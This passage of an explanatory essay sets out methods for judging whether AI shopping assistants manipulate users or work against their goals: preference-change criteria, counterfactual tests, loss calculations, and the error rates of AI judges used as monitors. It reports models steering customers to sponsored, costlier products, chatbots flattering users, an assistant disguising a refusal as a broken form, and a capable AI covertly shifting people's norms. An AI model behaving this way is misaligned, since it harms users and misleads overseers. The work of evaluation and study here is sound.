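| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

They argue that the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings is closest to final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. This may help explain why chatbots flatter users.

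Their own proposal, ParetoUD, considers only policies that are *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that they do at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could reach. From these, it picks a policy that no other member of the set improves on for one reward function without doing worse on another. The photography pitch fails because the saver scores it at −0.6. Telling her about a refurbished phone with the better camera at £200 might pass, since the saver loses nothing and the photographer gains. But it would fail if some possible conversation could leave her disliking second-hand goods, because that version of her would rate it below inaction.

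We can't choose among the eight on mathematical grounds alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence, with the same numbers, can seem welcome or objectionable depending on the story that goes with it. The figures for the new photographer would also fit a user who became interested in online betting because of an assistant and was just as glad about it. Most people would judge the two cases differently, for reasons the model doesn't include.

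### Reflective endorsement as a constraint

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that ParetoUD is too cautious to be useful and that influence on people's preferences is normal. They would have a system aim at the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her. One limit is *reflective endorsement*:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is her preference state at the end, and D measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back from there. D is high if she can see a readily available alternative she would have preferred. ε is how much dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

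This constraint allows changes that ParetoUD would forbid, such as a course that a student resented at first and later valued. But it evaluates each change using the preferences that the change produced, so it would allow the contented gambler's change as well as the new photographer's. The delayed ratings discussed earlier have the same weakness, so the other limits have to protect against cases like the gambler's.

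*Bounded influence* caps how far her expected preferences may differ from what they would have been under a baseline policy. One cap applies to the gap at each moment and another to the total over time. As written, the first cap limits distance, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. In the phone example the gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a cap of 0.2 would rule out the conversation. It would also rule out an evening class that had the same effect. To allow for such cases, the baseline can vary with the setting, and for an educational system it might be a human tutor.

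*Epistemic integrity* requires a system not to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences. If the assistant had interested her in the expensive phone by claiming that cheap ones can't take clear pictures, it would fail this requirement even if she was pleased with the result. A pitch that never mentioned the cheap phone could pass, because she would be no more wrong about that phone than before.

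Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the tolerances open, and describe them as partly moral choices. They also accept that comparing against no intervention works badly when a person's current path contains harm, as with addiction. They have not tested the proposal, so it is best read as a list of what a designer would need to decide.

### Byrnes's argument that there is no exact line

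In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes doubts that better definitions will solve this.

1. Helping someone means helping her get what she wants.
2. What she wants is partly undecided, and other people can change it. Even a true fact can do so.
3. People intuitively separate counsel from manipulation by asking where a choice came from. If it began with her own free will, somebody advised her. If it traces back to somebody else's will, that person manipulated her.
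4. But her will has causes too, such as her biology and her surroundings. The better an observer can predict her, the less sense it makes to say that a choice began with her.
5. Much of what remains is approval. People call influence they like "counsel" or "inspiration", and influence they dislike "manipulation".

Byrnes currently guesses that manipulation has no exact definition that would help in building safe AI. He is thinking of future systems far more capable than a shopping assistant. Such a system might have the goal of avoiding manipulation and also some other aim of its own. He expects it could gradually shift people's norms towards that aim while classing everything it did as helpful counsel.

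Step 4 seems right to me, but it shows only that we can't draw the line by a choice's *origin*. Causes can still differ in other ways, such as whether they would have operated if the facts had been different. A vague line can also have clear cases on both sides. Byrnes needs a more precise one because a powerful system would search for the gaps in any vague rule. An evaluator sorting past conversations can tolerate some borderline cases, unless developers start training the model to pass the evaluator's tests.

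### Replies to the argument

One reply separates *plans* from *terminal goals*, the things a person wants for their own sake. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, had suggested penalising an AI for any change in a person's values compared with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms answered that telling him the shop is closed changes his plan to go there but not his values, while harrowing stories about pigs could change how much he cares about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated the objection, but he still doesn't see how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

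The distinction lets an evaluator set aside many cases of apparent goal change. If the user switches phones because she learns that the cheap one takes clear pictures, her terminal goals haven't changed and the ordinary tests apply. The distinction doesn't help with the new photographer, whose terminal goals did change. Harms acknowledges that his penalty would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy.

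Another possible test is whether the influence depends on the assistant's claims being true. The sample photographs would have impressed her less if the camera were poor, but "You obviously have an artist's eye" would have worked just as well on someone without one. An evaluator can run this test by changing the facts and checking whether the pitch changes too. It catches flattery and false urgency, but a selection of true facts can pass it, and claims like "photography is worth your weekends" are hard to call true or false.

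Others would *let people judge case by case*. They think that telling counsel from manipulation takes judgement, that people are fairly good at it, and that an AI could be told to report anything they might object to. Byrnes worries that a system could gradually shift that judgement as well. This is a serious problem for a system that talks to everyone for years, but less so for an evaluation, which can use judges who have never spoken to the assistant.

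The last reply is to *keep the model from aiming at what the user ends up wanting*. The model would supply relevant information and be indifferent to the result. Byrnes thinks this fits people's intuitions well, but he rejects it because he most wants advanced AI to discover important and surprising truths and explain them. To do that, the AI has to notice where people are confused and work out how to clear up the confusion. He doubts that it could explain anything new and unintuitive without caring whether people understood. An AI that cared about this would be aiming at their beliefs, which are entangled with their desires.

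The AI could aim for people to understand the arguments fully without aiming for them to accept the conclusion. I find this answer persuasive for an assistant in a phone shop, which can make sure a customer understands the total cost of a payment plan without trying to steer her towards a particular phone. It is less convincing for a tutor or a therapist, whose job includes changing what people care about.

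### What an evaluator can still check

Without an exact line, the evaluator can still collect evidence about how the change came about.

*Did she know about the influence and its motive?* Carroll and colleagues note in their earlier paper on defining manipulation that people can't consent to influence they are unaware of, and may fail to resist it. Before mentioning commission, the evaluator can ask her an open question, such as "What do you think the assistant was trying to do?" The evaluator then tells her that the shop earns more on the £700 phone and measures *w* again. If *w* stays near 0.3, her interest in photography doesn't depend on having trusted the seller, but if *w* returns to 0.7, her interest probably did depend on that trust. Her knowing about the influence isn't enough to clear the assistant, because people can notice a sales technique and still give in to it.

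The evaluator can test whether the other side would have moved her equally by building a second assistant that argues for the flat as skilfully as the first argues for photography. The evaluator then randomly assigns savers to hear one assistant, both or neither. The table shows two possible results, again with invented figures.

| What users hear | Weight on cost, first pattern | Weight on cost, second pattern |
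|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Photography only | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Photography, then the flat | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The flat, then photography | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In the first pattern, users care about whatever they heard about last, so the new goal depends more on the assistant than on them. In the second, photography keeps most of its appeal after users hear both sides, in either order. This is better evidence that the assistant helped them find something they value, though betting might produce the same pattern because it is hard to stop.

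*Does she endorse how she was changed?* She may like the result and still object to how it came about. As Byrnes remarks, a brainwashed person would by definition be happy about it in hindsight, so ideally she should judge the method beforehand. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they reject that way of coming to want something. In the interview a week earlier, the evaluator can ask her which kinds of change she would accept. She may be happy to become keen on photography through seeing good photographs, but object strongly if an assistant kept bringing it up to earn a commission.

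If nobody interviewed the user in time, the evaluator can describe the conversation to other savers who haven't used the assistant and ask whether they would accept being changed in that way. The user should also read the description, with the motive included. Her objection would count heavily, and more than her approval, because she likes the outcome.

These answers help the evaluator decide which goals to use when scoring the purchase. If she knew what the assistant was doing, stayed interested after hearing the other side, and had said in advance that she would accept such a change, the evaluator can reasonably use her new goals, for a score of +0.4. If the assistant hid its motive and her interest fades once she learns of it, the evaluator should use the goals that similar users had without the assistant, for a score of −0.4. When the answers are mixed, the evaluator should report both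 scores and the reasons for each.

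## Deciding whether the evidence supports a verdict

How well an evaluator needs to know a user's goals depends on what the assistant is accused of. Suppose a shop's web page lists a phone for £200 and the shop's assistant sells a customer the same phone for £260. She is £60 worse off whether she cares more about saving money or about the camera, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which. But if the assistant steers her from the £200 phone to a £700 one with a better camera, she is worse off only if cost matters more to her than the camera. The evaluator can't be more confident in that accusation than in her preference for saving money, and should be less confident if she might have bought the £700 phone anyway.

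In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of the first kind. They asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights that differed only in that one was sponsored and nearly twice as expensive. The instructions encouraged but didn't require the models to favour sponsors. Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In another version, the customer could afford only the cheaper flight. Models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average, even though it is hard to think of a goal that this advice would serve.

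Many complaints contain both kinds of accusation. If the assistant sells her the £700 phone on a plan that costs £840, and she could have paid outright, she loses £140 whichever goal she had. The evaluator can uphold that part of the complaint without ruling on the choice of phone.

### The loss under each goal

The general rule has four steps.

1. List the goals that are still live, meaning those that the evidence hasn't made negligible.
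2. Under each one, subtract the value of what she would have had at the baseline from the value of what she got.
3. Add up the posterior probabilities of the goals under which she did worse.
4. Report that total along with the size of the loss, and any gain under the other goals.

The user's five earlier purchases gave "lowest cost" a probability of 0.82. As in the experiment with known goals, we assume that a saver would pay £300 extra for the better camera and a photographer would pay £800 extra.

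| What the assistant did | Effect on a saver | Effect on a photographer | Probability that she did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged £260 for the £200 phone | −£60 | −£60 | 1 |
| Steered her from the £200 phone to the £700 one | −£200 | +£300 | 0.82 |
| Did the same, on the £840 plan | −£340 | +£160 | 0.82 |

The average effect in the second row is −£110. But under other plausible behavioural models, the probability of "lowest cost" is as low as 0.57, which raises the average to +£15. An evaluator who reported only the average would hide that she is still more likely to have lost than gained.

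In the sponsored-question experiment, Li also tried a stricter rule, certifying a recommendation only if its loss stayed within 0.05 under every set of preferences that fitted the customer's answer. After neutral questions, 34 of 40 cases passed, compared with 16 after slanted ones. But the sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of the slanted cases, and only four of those passed. An assistant can therefore fail this test even when nobody lost out, though passing it is good evidence in its favor.

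The evaluator can also measure in money how strongly an assistant favours a product. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) did this for AI agents that shop for users, pricing the influence of cues such as sellers' badges and endorsements over 113,472 trials. Cues that seemed equally strong when the products cost the same differed widely when measured in money. In the phone example, the evaluator could raise the price of the expensive phone until the assistant stops recommending it.

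### Whether the assistant made the difference

The table assumes that she would otherwise have bought the cheap phone, but nobody knows this in a single case. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people chose a promoted book with the persuasive chatbot, compared with 22.4% with the search page. So at least 63% of the people who chose a promoted book with the chatbot would not have chosen one with the search page. The other 37% might have chosen one anyway, and a transcript doesn't show which group a reader belongs to.

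In the invented results for the phone test, half the savers who used the assistant that earned commission on the £700 phone bought it, compared with a tenth of those who used the information sheet. If the assistant talked no savers out of buying the phone, about 80% of those who bought it after using the assistant would not have bought it with the sheet.

With these results, the evaluator can also count the disputed purchase as evidence, which the earlier calculation left out. All the photographers bought the £700 phone from this assistant, compared with half of the savers, so her purchase halves the odds that she is a saver and lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.69. Multiplying this by 0.8 gives a probability of 0.55 that the assistant undermined her. Under the other behavioural models, that probability ranges from 0.32 to 0.80.

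Having a model read the transcript adds little. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict how far each person's rating of a statement had moved during a conversation. Its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, compared with about 16 for predicting no change for everyone.

### Undermining, error and refusal

A bad result for the user can have several explanations, such as the commission or an old price list. Different evidence supports each one.

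| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The assistant favours the operator | Its recommendation changes when the commission moves to the other phone |
| It favours expensive phones in general | It recommends the £700 phone wherever the commission is |
| Incompetence | Its mistakes favour either phone, and it makes similar ones when the shop has nothing to gain |
| Honest error | The problem disappears when someone corrects the price list |
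| Justified refusal | It tells her that it is refusing, and applies the same published rule to both phones |

In the phone test, sales shifted to the cheap phone when the commission did, which an old price list wouldn't cause. Moving the commission is better than only changing its size. Wu and colleagues tried rates of 1%, 10% and 20%, and found that models responded less consistently to the rate than to the customer's interests. This may be partly because some models already recommended the sponsored flight nearly every time.

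Some of the results look more like confusion than loyalty to the company. When told to serve only the customer, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, and in many cases over 90% of the time.

An evaluator can test for incompetence by asking the model for the same comparison in a simpler form. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that when users asked for a neutral comparison table, open models made sponsored recommendations 47 times less often and OpenAI's models stopped making them. These models could evidently compare the products, so inability doesn't explain why they otherwise recommended sponsored ones.

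Broken output can also distort a measurement. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) had a model write sales messages for a travel agency and checked them for six faults, including refusals, repeated templates and leaked internal codes. A simulated traveller then judged each offer twice, once with the sales message and once with the facts alone, and accepted 7.69 percentage points more offers with the sales message. Liu suggests that a compliance report could state this as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions.

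That sentence would mislead. All 143 offers were borderline, so a message could easily change the decision. The comparison also can't separate the effect of commission from the effect of any friendly description. Separating them would require a third message, written by a model with no commission to earn. The model that wrote the messages also failed one of the six checks, because it refused or hedged 55.9% of the time and the limit was 20%.

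Evaluators should treat refusals separately. Suppose a user asks the assistant to overstate her income on a credit application for a phone. If it openly refuses, it may set back her goal of getting the phone, but it has a good reason. The evaluator should record both facts. If the assistant instead pretends that the application form is broken, she doesn't know it has refused, so she can't object or go elsewhere.

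Automated judges may miss intermediate cases, such as answers that give safe help instead of refusing. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a model's labels matched a human's on 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 safe, helpful answers.

Fixing a scoring rule in advance helps with messy real-world evidence. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X and looked for AI systems covertly pursuing goals of their own, or behaving in related ways. They counted an incident only if it scored at least 5 out of 9 on their rubric, which left 698 incidents.

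### When bad conversations are rare

A shop that wants to check every conversation will probably use a model as the judge. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is bad, which is close to the rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs in the Claude study. The judge catches 90% of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations:

- 100 are bad, and the judge flags 90 of them.
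- 99,900 are fine, and the judge flags 999 of them.

So 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%. A judge that caught every bad conversation would raise that share only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%.

AI judges tested in 2026 raised many more false alarms than this. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) prompted models to produce ten kinds of hidden influence, including covert product promotion, and asked other models to detect it. The last column of the table below applies the measured error rates to the 1-in-1,000 case.

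| Judge | Bad conversations caught | Others wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4, told what kind of influence to look for | 82% | 11% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4, not told | 73% | 10% | 0.7% |
| o3, not told | 48% | 3% | 1.6% |

The influence in these tests was obvious and confined to one reply, so subtle steering over a long chat would probably be harder to detect. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that the EU's ban on manipulative AI assumes a better detector than anyone has. Newer judges may do better, but GPT-5.4 was no better overall than the older GPT-4.1. Evaluators should therefore measure the error rates of whichever judge they use.

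Other studies found similar problems. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 26% of harmless conversations with AI companions, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that look for faulty citations. If 2% of citations were faulty, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. The ranking of the judges doesn't depend on how rare the problem is, so an evaluator can still use a balanced benchmark to choose among them.

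*PreAct-Bench* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for judges that try to predict unethical behaviour by a model. A judge should miss at most 25% of bad cases, and at least 70% of its flags should be correct when 8% of cases are bad. A judge that only just met this standard would wrongly flag about 2.8% of good cases. If only 1 case in 1,000 were bad, fewer than 3% of that judge's flags would be correct.

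A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. If both judges had the error rates from the worked example and their errors were fully independent, 89% of the conversations they both flagged would be bad. Two models with similar training are unlikely to be that independent. A single judge with the same error rates could instead check only conversations that users complained about. If 1 complaint in 20 were justified, 83% of its flags would be right. But fewer than a quarter of the people Salvi and colleagues' chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias, so most would have had no reason to complain.

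#### Estimating a rate with a poor judge

A judge that is useless for accusing anyone can still help to estimate how common a problem is. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It samples risky content more heavily, then reweights the results so that they represent what users saw. When the judge's errors matter, the system can correct for them:

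true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

For the worked example, this gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But if the false-alarm rate were 1.05%, the true rate would be less than 0.05%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.02 percentage points would take nearly a million harmless conversations. For a problem this rare, the shop needs either a judge with far fewer false alarms or people to check samples of both the conversations the judge flagged and those it passed.

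### How far human raters agree

Researchers usually test a judge against human labels, but people often disagree about what a user wanted and whether she got it. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers labelled chatbot conversations by whether the user's task was completed, partly completed or not completed. They agreed on 62% of them, with a kappa of 0.25. Many disagreements were about conversations with no clear task, such as one where the user only wrote "Hi", so agreement should be higher when the user is plainly shopping for a phone.

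Labeling what a user has written is easier than inferring what she wants. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) compared a model's labels for the intent behind users' messages with experts' labels. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 when the model could see the message and 0.60 when it had to predict the intent from the conversation so far. An evaluator asking about a deposit that the user never mentioned has a harder task than either of these.

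The cause of a failure is also hard to agree on. In *Mind the Goal* (2025), human reviewers disagreed with a group of models about the cause in 17% of conversations. In 13%, they disagreed about where one goal ended and the next began, or about the quality of the replies.

A judge can't do much better than the people who check it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), raters classified what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a human, and 0.54 between two humans. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that three models with the same detailed definitions were unanimous about users' intent more often than three people were. But the models may agree because they make the same mistakes. A better check is to run the judge on conversations from an experiment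 that recorded users' goals beforehand.

### How sure to be

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. It makes sense to act on a charge if its probability is higher than

cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing).

If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as letting a real case go, the evaluator should make an accusation only when the probability that the case is real is at least 19/20, or 0.95. If releasing a harmful assistant is four times as bad as delaying a harmless one, the evaluator should delay release when the probability that the assistant is harmful is at least 1/5, or 0.2. These ratios are value judgements, so the evaluator should set them before seeing the results.

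| Use | Suggested requirement |
|---|---|
| Research estimate | No threshold for single conversations. Give a corrected rate, with an interval that includes uncertainty about the judge's errors |
| Release decision | Delay if the probability that some group of users loses more than a set amount, such as £10 each, is above 0.2 |
| Accusation in a single case | A probability of at least 0.95 under every behavioural model still in use, after a person has read the conversation and the shop has had a chance to reply |

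The steering claim has a probability of 0.55 for the user in the example, well short of the last requirement. The overcharging claim could meet that requirement with a receipt and a copy of the web page.

### When the goal stays unclear

The evaluator should first ask the user, if she is available. In Li's experiment, asking a neutral question whenever a recommendation failed the worst-case test reduced the average loss to almost zero (0.0008).

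If the evaluator can't reach her or she has no settled answer, the evaluator can give a conditional finding, such as "If she was saving, the assistant cost her £200." The evaluator may also be able to criticise the assistant for something that doesn't depend on her goal, such as not asking about her budget or not mentioning the cheaper phone. A probability of 0.5 shouldn't become a finding that the assistant half-undermined her.

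### A one-page report

The form below covers both the assistant and one customer's complaint. The figures are invented and mostly come from the earlier examples.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Charge | The assistant steers savers to the £700 phone |
| Goals used | What each user intended before the conversation, within any limits she stated |
| Baseline | An information sheet listing every phone, its full cost and sample photographs |
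| Effect on savers | £80 worse off on average (95% interval: £60 to £100) |
| Effect on photographers | £30 better off on average |
| Likely cause | The commission. Moving it to the cheap phone cut the share buying the £700 phone from 70% to 27% |
| Method of influence | The assistant often left out the £200 phone. Reviewers found no false statements |
| Later views | After seeing the sheet, 31% of the assistant's customers would choose differently, compared with 17% of the sheet's |
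| Main assumptions | Users do better than chance at getting what they want, and the choice experiment measured the value of the camera fairly well |
| Finding on the assistant | It undermines savers. Delay the release until a new test shows a loss below £10 |
| Finding on manipulation | Supported under definitions that count misleading omissions. Open under those that require intent |
| Finding on the customer's complaint | Not established. The probability that the assistant undermined her is 0.55 (range: 0.32 to 0.80). If it did, she lost £200 |
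| Evidence that could change this | Which phone she endorses after a day with the sheet, and what two of the other shops had in stock when she bought from them |
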